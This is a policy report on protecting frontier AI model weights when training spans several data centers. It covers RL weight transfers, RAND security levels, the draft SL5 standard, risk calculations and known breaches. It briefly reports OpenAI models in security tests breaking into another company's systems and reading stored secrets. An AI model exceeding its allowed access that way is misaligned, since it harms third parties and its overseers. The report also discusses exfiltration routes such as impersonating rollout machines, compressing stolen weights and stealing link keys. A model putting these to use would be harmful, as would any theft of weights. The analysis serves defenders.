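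Composer 2 is closer to what a frontier developer might do. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a published model with about a trillion weights, and trained it further for its own product. The trainer stayed in one cluster, but *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe that another company, Fireworks AI, owned or managed. After every step, Cursor uploaded the update to shared cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloaded it and rebuilt the complete weights. The weights were therefore present at more sites, and a second company's systems had access to them.

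Some machines used in reinforcement learning don't need the weights. Composer 2 trained by editing code and running programs on simulated computers, which Cursor ran on ordinary processors in four regions. These processors carried out the model's commands without needing its weights, so a developer could put them at less secure sites without creating more copies of the weights.

| System or run | Model size (weights) | Where the rollouts ran | How new weights arrived |
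|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar and colleagues) | 32 billion | Volunteers' machines worldwide | All 62 GB, through relay servers |
| TensorHub test (Ye and colleagues) | 9 billion | 8 chips in a second data center | One full transfer per update, then local copying |
| Composer 2 (*Composer 2 Technical Report*) | About 1 trillion | Clusters in the US and Europe | Changes only, through shared cloud storage |
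| AuroraRL (Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*) | 4 to 14 billion | Up to four regions on three continents | Changes only, through one relay per region |

### Sending only the changes

Cursor could send Composer 2's weights around the world so often because rounding leaves most of them unchanged from one step to the next. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) explains that neighboring values near 1 are about 0.008 apart in the usual 16-bit format, while a reinforcement learning step might move a weight by 0.000003. Most steps are therefore too small to change a weight's 16-bit value, and change it only in the 32-bit master copy.

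A trainer can therefore send a list of the weights that changed and their new values. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1–2% of the 16-bit weights changed per step in the models the researchers trained. Between two regions of Amazon's cloud, a full copy of a trillion-weight model took 87.5 minutes to transfer, while the changes took between 150 and 300 seconds, even when the researchers assumed that 3% or 5% of the weights had changed. The receiving machines ended up with exactly the same weights as after a full transfer.

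Ruan and colleagues used the same approach to train models over ordinary connections between regions, at speeds within 9% of an ideal single data center. They note that pre-training typically uses a learning rate about 100 times higher than reinforcement learning does, so far more weights change at each step. The savings may also depend on the optimizer, because Jiang's explanation applies to Adam and he leaves open whether it holds for Muon, which NVIDIA used for its 2-trillion-weight model.

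A thief who intercepted one list of changes would have only a small part of the model. But the rollout sites still need a complete starting copy, and the system may have to send another from time to time. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* describes putting a full copy into shared storage at regular intervals and the changes there in between. The storage then contains everything needed to rebuild the latest version, so if it is at a separate site, that site has a complete copy too.

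### Thousands of transfers in the example

Suppose the developer in the 2-trillion-weight example keeps the trainer at one site and generates rollouts at three others. Reinforcement learning lasts two weeks, with an update every ten minutes, or about 2,000 in total. The table shows how much data the training site would send if each rollout site received every update once.

| What each rollout site receives | Size per update | Total sent to three sites |
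|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 4 TB | 24,000 TB |
| All weights at 4 bits | 1 TB | 6,000 TB |
| Changes to the 16-bit weights, at about 2% of full size | 0.08 TB | 480 TB, plus any full copies |

With full transfers, the training site would send out 6,000 complete copies in two weeks. Each would normally replace the one before it, so the rollout sites would accumulate thousands of versions only if someone saved them. A thief who had stolen version 1,900 would also gain little from version 1,901. The increase from one site with complete weights to four therefore matters more than the number of transfers, and would matter just as much if the developer updated the rollout sites only 200 times.

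Each rollout site can also hold many copies. A training replica in the example fills 1,000 chips, but the 4-bit version needs only eight. A rollout site with 1,000 chips could hold 125 copies, each on a single eight-chip machine. An intruder who controlled one such machine could take the whole model, whereas a training replica's weights are spread over many machines. Reinforcement learning comes late in training, so even the first version sent to the rollout sites would reflect nearly all the pre-training.

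Frequent transfers make theft harder to notice. Each one is an approved transfer of the complete weights out of the training site, and software has to release them automatically because nobody could review one every few minutes. An unapproved copy would add less than 0.02% to the 24,000 TB of outgoing traffic. A thief who could pass off their own machine as a rollout machine might not need to break into the trainer. Prime Intellect's relay servers accepted connections only from machines currently registered for the run. This would make impersonation harder, but it wouldn't stop a thief who had taken over a registered machine.

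Sending only the changes would make a stolen copy easier to spot, because a full 4 TB copy is about 50 times the size of a normal update. It would also let the developer set a much lower limit on outgoing data. Neither measure protects the copies already at the rollout sites.

Some of those sites may later receive the finished model anyway, to serve customers. Using them for rollouts would then expose the weights there earlier, without increasing the number of sites that eventually hold them. But a developer that planned to keep the model for internal use would be sending the weights to three sites that would not otherwise need them.

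## What do security plans require about copies and sites?

Neither of the two most detailed plans for protecting model weights sets a maximum number of sites. RAND's 2024 report allows a developer to keep copies in several places at every security level, as long as it protects each one. The draft SL5 standard also allows several sites, but it forbids the fast network connections that training one model across them would normally need. People often describe both as plans for keeping weights at "a few hardened sites", which is a fair guess at how a developer would follow them, but neither requires it.

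### RAND's security levels

RAND lists the minimum measures that experts thought necessary for each of its security levels, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below. It presents these lists as benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a set of rules to enforce. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states.

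SL1 has no rule about the number of copies. The developer keeps most of them with standard cloud providers and logs who opens them.

At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. In its summary of this level, RAND calls it critical to centralize all copies on "a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems". But the detailed rules still let researchers copy the weights to another server, and the developer may not know about every copy. The developer must either block copies that break the security rules or regularly search its network for them. Any standard cloud provider's data center satisfies the physical requirements, so a developer could meet SL2 with weights in dozens of data centers.

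The phrase "a few sites" comes mainly from RAND's SL3. At this level, the developer keeps weights in a "small number of centrally managed locations", and employees can't make additional copies on their own. RAND doesn't say what counts as small, but it mentions separate copies for training, research and production, so it evidently had at least three in mind.

One site can contain several locations in this sense. Three storage systems in one building, for example, would be three locations. The 129 checkpoints left over from the hypothetical 90-day run would presumably count as one location if all were in the same storage system.

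To make another full copy of the weights at SL3, the developer needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, and the developer has to record them. RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies. It gives "setting up a new data center" as one example of a legitimate reason to copy the weights, so it expected developers at SL3 to add sites.

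### Applying SL3 to a training run

The approval rule works fairly well for synchronous training, in which the developer normally sends the weights to each site only once. Executives would have to approve each new site, but not each training step.

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the rule. In the example with three rollout sites, the training site sends out 6,000 complete copies in two weeks, far too many for executives to approve individually. The developer could instead ask them to approve three standing copies that software keeps up to date. That would respect the limit on the number of copies but remove the human check on each transfer. RAND doesn't discuss this case.

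SL3 also restricts whose machines can hold the weights. A developer may use a cloud provider, but only on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines it doesn't share with other organizations. No third-party service may have access to the weights. This would probably rule out the arrangement for Composer 2, in which another company owned or managed the clusters that generated rollouts.

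RAND's rules are less clear about sites that hold only part of a model, as in a pipeline. In its guidance on output limits, RAND warns that a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from as little as a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model. This seems most plausible if the stolen quarter includes whole experts and all the parts that every token passes through, not just the first quarter of the layers. Still, the warning is a reason to protect a site that holds a third of the layers as if it held the whole model.

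### Isolation at SL4 and SL5

At SL4, the developer keeps weights only in what RAND calls protected setups, which are physically separate from the outside world and have a few tightly controlled connections to it. A setup can be as small as one machine or as large as a data center. RAND allows several setups, each with its own copy of the weights.

SL4 conflicts with multi-site training because it limits how much data can leave a setup. The developer enforces this limit with hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests capping a setup's total output over a year at about 5% of the size of the weights. For the 2-trillion-weight example, that is 200 GB a year at 16 bits per weight. In ordinary synchronous training, each site would send about 4 TB of gradients at every step, which is 20 times the yearly limit.

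A developer might try to avoid this by treating two connected sites as one protected setup and applying the limit only to traffic leaving the pair. RAND's largest example of a setup is a single data center, and it doesn't say whether a setup could be larger. The 5% figure is also provisional. RAND calls for more research on it, and the experts it interviewed disagreed about whether output limits work at all.

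SL5 allows two ways to store weights. One is on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB of data may leave per month by any route, including on paper. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 months to remove a 1 TB version of the example model. RAND expected developers to train models on such a network.

The other option is a sealed device that can run and fine-tune a model but can't output its weights. RAND based the idea on hardware security modules, which organizations use to guard their most important encryption keys. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models, but it expected developers to use them for all deployment, including on other organizations' premises. It noted that serving a model would require many of these devices.

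A developer at SL5 could therefore have more copies of the weights, in more places, than one at SL3. The devices would provide much of the protection that SL3 gets from central management. RAND's higher levels restrict much more tightly how weights can leave a system, but they don't steadily reduce the number of systems that hold them.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI developers and data center companies. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it aims to let American developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Because buildings and chips take years to prepare, Thiergart and colleagues limited this version to measures that developers would have to start on early.

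The standard applies to "covered models", which the developer itself has designated as needing SL5 protection. A developer could still train its other models across any number of sites.

The draft describes two layers of protection. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is not connected to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several data centers and remote offices, joined by encrypted links, if every facility meets all the SL5 requirements. Researchers work on this network, and AI models run experiments there.

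The inner layer consists of the weight enclaves, which contain every system that reads a covered model's weights. Researchers can't write and run code there interactively, and they must test and sign each program before it enters. A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to stop a thief from removing the weights even if every other defense fails.

Although each enclave has to fit within one facility, a developer can have enclaves at several. The draft gives no maximum, but the developer can't connect enclaves directly by network. To move more data out of an enclave than the hardware limit allows, the developer has to carry it on encrypted drives or other physical media.

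Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across enclaves "may prove infeasible" under these rules. They offer one speculative alternative, in which enclaves do reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. A few drives can hold 4 TB, so the amount of data wouldn't be a problem, but the delay would. If each update took ten minutes, every enclave would make 144 updates between exchanges, whereas sites in Google DeepMind's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps. Those tests covered pre-training, so they are only a rough guide to how well daily exchanges would work in reinforcement learning.

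The same schedule looks much worse for pre-training, because with five-second steps each enclave would take more than 17,000 steps between exchanges. A pipeline would not work at all, because each site needs the others' results many times per step.

The ban on network connections is provisional. The draft lists as a major open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on this and say it may change their requirements. If they became convinced that such links were safe, they could permit training across enclaves and still require each enclave to be in one facility.

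The draft also doesn't define "facility". An appendix leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Microsoft's Wisconsin data center has three buildings that run as one cluster, and the draft doesn't specify whether one enclave could cover all three. Enclave traffic between buildings would need physically protected cables as well as encryption.

The table applies RAND's levels and the draft standard to arrangements from earlier sections. Some entries are interpretations because neither document discusses these cases directly.

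| Arrangement | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training at three sites | Allowed if several people approve each site's copy | Gradients would exceed the output limit, unless the sites count as one setup | Not over a network; impractical by physical media |
| Checkpoint backup at a second site | Allowed with approval | Allowed in another protected setup, but a network transfer would exceed the output limit | Allowed if carried on encrypted physical media |
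| Rollouts at three of the developer's other sites | Allowed with approval, though it is unclear whether each update needs its own | Frequent updates would exceed the output limit | Allowed if new weights travel on physical media, which would make updates infrequent |
| Rollouts on another company's clusters | Probably not allowed | Not allowed | Only in an enclave that meets every requirement |

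### Inference data centers and newer standards

RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models and protecting them from the most capable states. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as intended.

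RAND believes developers could now build these facilities with proven technology, though in 2024 it judged SL5 to be out of reach. Its view changed partly because these facilities would only run finished models, so they could use fixed software and exchange little data with the outside. Such restrictions suit training much less well, because engineers often change the code and a multi-site run must constantly send data between sites.

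RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that their limited connections and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. They would also be a poor fit for reinforcement learning rollouts that need new weights every few minutes. If a developer built several inference data centers, each would be another well-protected site with a complete copy of the weights.

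RAND has also been developing a standard for SL3. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented it at a July 2026 workshop on AI data center security, in the same session as Lisa Thiergart's talk on the SL5 standard. The workshop program, published by NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, gives only the titles of the talks, so it doesn't show whether RAND has replaced "a small number" of locations with a definite figure.

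In the same month, NIST published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines. The draft covers the systems through which people access, manage, compute and store data, but leaves the site's perimeter, buildings, suppliers and staff to a separate project. A developer has to duplicate those parts of a security plan whenever it opens a new site, so the draft does little to help a developer decide how many sites to have.

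### What developers have committed to

The leading developers have published policies that base security requirements on what their models can do. In 2025, these policies described which attackers to stop in much more detail than where to keep the weights.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly RAND's SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. A developer that followed RAND closely would therefore have to limit a model that needs SL3 to a small number of locations. But Google committed only to security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, so it can use different measures.

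Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for strong perimeters, access controls, encryption and physical security to protect the weights of its more capable models. When the company put these protections into effect for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. This limit could make it harder to train a model across sites if it applies to traffic between Anthropic's own data centers.

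OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required stronger security controls, such as layered defenses and restricted access, once a model reached "High" capability. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework aimed to protect high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and from insiders. None of the four companies' policies set a maximum number of sites or complete copies.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and wrote that no security incident had prompted it.

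Postponing pretraining to improve security makes sense, because a developer that waited until the end of the run would already have exposed the weights for months. But Amodei doesn't mention the number of sites or copies in his explanation of the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic could have been strengthening security at one data center, at several, or in the software that connects them.

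### The case for using few sites

None of these plans makes a full argument for keeping weights at as few sites as possible, but several give reasons that support doing so.

RAND comes closest to restricting copies and sites. It calls centralizing the weights a prerequisite for many other forms of control, because a developer can't monitor or restrict access to copies it doesn't know about. This is a strong argument against untracked copies on researchers' servers, but a weaker one against a second training site, which the developer would know about and could manage centrally.

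A related argument is that weights are easier to confine than other secrets. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights contrasts research ideas with weights, which "can be centralized and secured". Employees can carry ideas in their heads, but they can't memorize 4 TB of numbers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly treats the size of the weights as an unusual advantage for defenders. That advantage largely disappears on a link that already carries several terabytes every few seconds. This is a reason to avoid fast links between sites, but it applies less to sites that each hold a copy and rarely exchange data.

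The cost of hardening each site is a more practical reason for developers to use few sites. Under the draft SL5 standard, the areas that hold weights must follow US government rules for rooms that handle intelligence secrets. These areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and double-door entrances that admit only authorized people. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Fast-response guards and vetted equipment add to the cost. A developer would have to provide all of this again at each new site.

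Time may constrain developers more than money does. A developer that wants to be able to switch to SL5 within six months can use only sites it designed for that purpose years earlier. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that neither existing data centers nor AI developers were secure enough to prevent a state from stealing weights. The report also warns that American data centers depend on Chinese-made components, many of which an attacker could use for surveillance. If the report is right, developers will at first have few suitable sites, whether or not a standard limits the number.

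Public funding could ease this constraint. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop better security for hardware, software, staff and facilities. If the program produced building designs and vetted components that developers could reuse, a second hardened site would cost less than the first. Each site would still need its own trusted guards and technicians.

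Monitoring is also difficult in a busy AI data center. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work on ordinary office networks may not handle the volume of traffic. Security staff who suspect a break-in may also hesitate to shut down a training run, because every lost hour of computing is expensive. With several sites, they would have to make this decision in more places, and stopping one site could hold up all the others.

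Concentration also has a drawback, because a site that does all of a developer's training is an especially valuable target. The foundation says that training sites in general hold an unprecedented amount of value in one place. An attacker who wanted to sabotage a model would also have only one site to disable. The draft SL5 standard aims to keep models available as well as secret, and availability is harder to protect with a single site. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping an encrypted backup at a second hardened site, without training there.

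Some policy researchers are asking what each site should be allowed to hold. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, a scoping paper from August 2026, starts from the limits on how much computing capacity the United States can build at home. It sets out to determine which assets and kinds of work could go abroad, and on what conditions. A developer could apply the same approach to its domestic sites. It could keep the weights of its most capable models at hardened sites and use the other sites for work that doesn't require those weights, such as preparing data or running the simulated computers used in reinforcement learning.

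## How much does an extra training site add to the risk of theft?

An extra site gives thieves another set of guards, technicians and building systems to target. It adds much less to the risk of theft through stolen passwords or flawed software, because the same password or flaw can often be used at all of a developer's sites. The total risk therefore depends heavily on how well the developer protects against these shared weaknesses, and on whether the new site is as secure as the others.

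### What makes each kind of attack more likely

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. It doesn't consider how each risk changes with the number of sites, but its descriptions suggest the following grouping.

| RAND's category | What the risk mainly grows with | What an extra training site adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access to systems | Sites | Another perimeter, with its own guards and locks |
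| Eavesdropping, leaked signals and access to isolated networks | Sites and the links between them | More places to listen from |
| Supply chain | Sites and shared products | Local contractors and building equipment, but usually the same chips and software |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery and planted staff | People with access | Local technicians and guards, but no more researchers |
| Ways around the main security system, such as forgotten copies | Systems to set up and keep track of | Another set of storage systems and settings |
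| Stolen credentials | People with accounts | A few more accounts |
| Unauthorized code | Shared software | Little |
| Flaws in the access control system | Shared software | Little |
| AI-specific attacks | Shared AI software and outside use of the model | Little |

The number of people with access usually grows more slowly than the number of sites. Suppose 60 researchers and engineers can read the weights from anywhere, and each site needs 40 technicians and guards who can get near the machines. Going from one site to three would raise the number with access from 100 to 180. The added staff would have less access than the researchers, since a guard can enter the building but has no account that can open the weights.

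Those 80 people still matter, because concern about insiders was one of the few points on which RAND's experts were converging. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of research ideas and found that experts considered spying through human sources the most serious threat. That finding applies only partly to weights, because nobody can give them away in conversation.

Some local weaknesses can give attackers access to much more than one site. In a theft from the retailer Target, attackers first hacked a heating and cooling contractor, then used its access to reach Target's network. The theft exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. A developer takes a similar risk if it gives a local contractor an account on its company-wide network. Physical security can also have weaknesses that are shared across sites, because many locks and cameras run on software. If every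 site uses the same brand of electronic lock, one flaw could weaken the perimeter of all of them.

RAND's experts largely agreed about how feasible ordinary hacking is, but disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and eavesdropping. Most of the risks that grow with the number of sites fall into these categories, so any estimate of the risk at a single site is especially uncertain.

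### A simple calculation

Let p be the chance that, in a given year, someone steals the weights through the weaknesses of one particular site, such as its staff or building. If the sites are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one of n sites is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because the weights stay secret only if every site holds out. If p is 2%, the risk is 2% with one site and 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, with three.

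Now add a shared route, such as a software flaw that would expose the weights wherever they are. If s is the yearly chance of a theft by this route, the total becomes

1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

All the inputs in the table are invented, so only the comparisons between cases mean anything.

| Case | One site | Three sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2% risk at each site, no shared route | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 2% risk at each site, 10% shared risk | 11.8% | 15.3% |
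| 2% risk at each site, 1% shared risk | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| No shared route, but one of the three sites has a 10% risk | 2.0% | 13.6% |

Adding two sites nearly triples the risk of theft if there is no shared route, but raises it by less than a third if there is a 10% shared risk. In the second case, a developer would reduce the risk more by improving its software and access controls than by closing sites. Keeping all three sites but halving the shared risk to 5% would bring the total to 10.6%, compared with 11.8% for a single site with the original shared risk.

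The number of sites matters more to a developer that has already closed most of the shared routes. In the third case, two extra sites more than double the total risk. A developer at SL5 would hope to be in roughly this position, with the weights on isolated networks and few ways to reach them except through a site's own staff, equipment or walls.

A single weak site can matter more than the number of sites. In the last case, closing one of the two strong sites would still leave a risk of 11.8%, while bringing the weak site up to the standard of the others would lower the risk to 5.9%.

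The risk also depends on how long each site holds the weights. Suppose two of the three sites in the first case hold them only during a 90-day training run, after which the developer erases every copy there. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the total is about 3.0% instead of 5.9%. Most of this reduction would be lost if the developer forgot to erase some checkpoints at those sites.

A pipeline in which each of three sites holds a third of the layers protects well against break-ins at individual sites, because a thief would have to succeed at all three to get the whole model. If each site has an independent 2% risk, the chance of that is 0.02³, or less than one in 100,000. But the split hardly protects against someone who controls the software that runs the sites. If that shared route had a 10% chance of exposing all three, the total risk would still be about 10%.

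### Weak sites and thin budgets

Real sites aren't independent, but this has a limited effect on the total risk. If each of the three sites has a 2% risk, the chance that at least one fails can't be more than 6%, however their risks are related. If the same weakness always caused all three to fail together, the chance would be 2%. The more serious problem with the calculation is that opening new sites can change the risk at each one.

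Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose a group can make only one serious attempt. If it has a 2% chance of success at each of three sites, its overall chance is 2%, the same as if there were only one site. If its chance at one of the sites is 10% instead, and it can tell which site that is, its overall chance rises to 10%. A state with more resources could try several sites, or the same site several times. RAND warns that its feasibility scores apply to a single operation, so the chance of at least one success is higher with many attempts.

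RAND warns that one less secure copy can defeat otherwise good security. The same reasoning applies to kinds of attack, because extra spending against one kind doesn't make up for weak defenses against another. Excellent software security at all three sites wouldn't compensate for poor physical guarding at one of them.

Most of RAND's examples of less secure copies are ones that organizations had neglected. Uber, for instance, kept backups of user data in a less protected system, which attackers broke into. RAND also mentions forgotten checkpoints left over from AI training. A second training site is much harder to forget, but a developer may open one in a hurry because power is available there, and start training before its security matches the first site's.

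A fixed security budget makes this more likely. Suppose the developer divides the money for one site among three, and this triples each site's risk from 2% to 6%. The total risk would then be 16.9%, compared with 5.9% if all three sites had full funding. Staff may be harder to spread across sites than money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that building up a supply of cleared staff takes sustained investment well before a developer needs them. A developer that opened two sites at once might have to split a small group of experienced people between them, or rely on newcomers.

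This example overstates how much an extra site weakens the others if much of the budget goes to work the developer can reuse at every site, such as testing a type of lock or looking for flaws in the training software. The larger that share is relative to spending on guards and technicians, the smaller the effect.

Identical sites can also share a hidden flaw. For the most sensitive research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest buying equipment for different groups of secrets through separate supply chains, so that a state that has compromised one supplier can't reach everything. This makes sense when each group of secrets is different, but it is less helpful when every site has the same complete weights, because a thief then needs only one compromised supplier. If each supplier had a 3% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 3% with one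 common supplier and 8.7% with three independent ones. Separate suppliers would be more useful for a pipeline, or against an attacker who wanted to disable all the sites at once.

Adding replicas inside an existing site avoids most of these problems, because the new replicas share the site's fence, staff and network. Sending a single copy to a new, poorly guarded site can therefore add more risk than going from 10 complete copies to 30 at one existing site, which a security plan based only on the number of copies would overlook.

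### How thieves have got in so far

Few thefts of valuable model weights are publicly known, so most of the evidence comes from thefts of other data. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 data breaches in the United States, almost 12% of which had some physical element. That figure probably includes lost laptops and paper files, so the share that involved entering a data center must be smaller. In about another 11%, the organization disclosed the information by accident.

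Thieves sometimes break into data centers. One facility in Chicago had four break-ins in two years. In the fourth, the attackers incapacitated a guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars, which suggests they wanted the hardware and not the data. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers forced their way into data centers across the country. A developer that put a training site in an unstable country could face the same risk, however good the locks were.

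Attacks through shared systems have reached far more victims at once, regardless of how many buildings the victims kept their data in. In 2022, hackers broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through one of its suppliers and gained access to 366 of its customers. In another case, attackers used one stolen cryptographic key to enter the email accounts of dozens of organizations.

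The known cases involving AI developers mostly depended on people with legitimate access. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak required anyone to break into a training site. Meta had been giving its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

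The best-documented theft by an employee involved technical documents instead of weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages from Google's network between 2022 and 2023 about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

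Ding already had access to the network, so he would have had the same opportunity to steal files whether Google owned one data center or fifty. Copying weights would be easier to notice than copying the files he took, because weights are much larger.

Contractors can also give outsiders access to a model in ways that have little to do with training sites. In April 2026, a group of outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without authorization, though Anthropic had released it only to selected partners. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended beyond the supplier's systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC, says that Anthropic reported ending the access. There is no sign that the group obtained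 the model's weights.

These cases suggest that people and shared systems have been more common routes than training sites, but they are weaker evidence about the most capable attackers. National security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about. States may also use different routes against well-protected targets. The attackers who sabotaged Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant with the Stuxnet program reportedly relied on a mechanic who could enter the facility, and attacked five of the plant's suppliers first. If a developer isolates its weights just as thoroughly, thieves will have more reason to target individual sites.

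### AI models that can hack

RAND's experts judged these risks in 2024, when AI models were much worse at hacking. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests exploited software flaws to enter another company's systems and OpenAI's own, where they could read 956 stored secrets. They had no help from anyone inside a data center.

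As AI gets better at hacking, the shared risk will probably increase most, because flaws in widely used software will become easier to find and exploit. If the shared risk in the earlier calculation doubled from 10% to 20%, the total would be 21.6% with one site and 24.7% with three. Closing two of the three sites would then reduce the total by only about an eighth.

But AI can also make individual sites more vulnerable, since each has its own locks, cameras, cooling controls and network settings. If the risk at each site also doubled, from 2% to 4%, the totals would be 23.2% and 29.2%, so the two extra sites would add 6 percentage points instead of about 3. A site with old or unusual building equipment might become a much easier target than the rest.

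Defenders can use the same skills. Cal-CSIC describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos for defensive security work. When a developer finds and fixes a flaw in software that its sites share, every site benefits. An AI model that finds software flaws is much less help against a bribed technician or a badly guarded entrance. If defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, a larger share of the remaining risk will come from people and buildings, so the number of sites will matter more.

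## Can the traffic between training sites be protected?

Developers can encrypt the traffic between training sites at full speed, which should stop most people who tap the fiber from reading it. It is unclear whether encryption over long distances is good enough against the most capable states. A fast link also undermines one of the best defenses against theft from inside a site, which is limiting outbound data so tightly that the weights can't leave.

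### Why a fast link undermines egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced controls on outgoing traffic that it described as "preliminary". They treat unusual outgoing traffic as a sign of theft, so that security systems can block it. Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed. To set up the controls, the company also had to work out where its data was going.

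This defense depends on the weights being much larger than anything the system needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption in the draft SL5 standard and call for other controls where it doesn't hold. The assumption holds for a model that answers questions, because text is small and easy to compress, but not for synchronous training, which produces a gradient for every weight.

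Suppose two sites train the 2-trillion-weight example together and exchange 4 TB of gradients in each direction every 10 seconds. The link has to carry 400 GB per second, or 3.2 terabits per second, each way. At that rate, it could send a full copy of the model in 10 seconds with 16-bit weights, or in 2.5 seconds with 4-bit weights.

RAND's illustrative egress limit is 400 KB per hour, or about 890 bits per second. The link between sites is about 3.6 billion times faster. A thief would need about 285 years to remove the 4-bit version of the weights at RAND's limit, but only 42 minutes using 0.1% of the link's capacity.

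A thief might shrink the weights further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief who can retrain the model afterwards could compress it to about 1 bit per weight. The example model would then be 250 GB, less than one second of traffic. RAND advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are in memory.

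### Does a link between two secure sites count as an exit?

RAND gives its 400 KB limit as an example for SL3, where authorized researchers may run any code on a server that holds the weights. The limit applies to the results they take out. It wasn't meant for training traffic, so a developer could argue that a link between two equally protected sites is internal, like a cable between two racks.

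This argument works at SL3, where the limit covers only some ways of using the weights. It is weaker at SL4, where RAND counts even the developer's own offices as outside a protected setup, so a connection isn't internal just because the same company owns both ends.

A link between sites also becomes less like a cable between racks as it gets longer, because it is harder to protect physically. Guards can watch a cable inside a building, but the fiber between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta crosses hundreds of miles of countryside, where only encryption would keep the traffic secret if someone tapped it.

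A thief who has tapped the fiber can read encrypted traffic by also stealing the key it was encrypted with. A strong key is typically 256 bits, or 32 bytes. An egress limit of 400 KB per hour would hold back 4 TB for centuries, but it would do little to stop the theft of a key, which could leave a site in less than a third of a second.

At an isolated site, a thief who has the key still needs to get the encrypted weights out. A long link that carries weights removes that obstacle by sending the encrypted weights outside the site. Two sites can be as secure as one only if the developer can keep the link's keys secret and trust the equipment that uses them.

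### What the traffic would reveal

How much a wiretapper would gain from readable traffic depends on how the developer splits the run.

| Use of the link | What crosses it | What a wiretapper could get |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous data parallelism | Gradients | Updates for a checkpoint they already have |
| FSDP across sites | Weights and gradients | All the weights within one step |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Fragments of the weights | All the weights within 24 steps |
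| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients | No weights directly |
| Sending new weights to rollout sites | All the weights, or only the changes | A complete copy from one full transfer |
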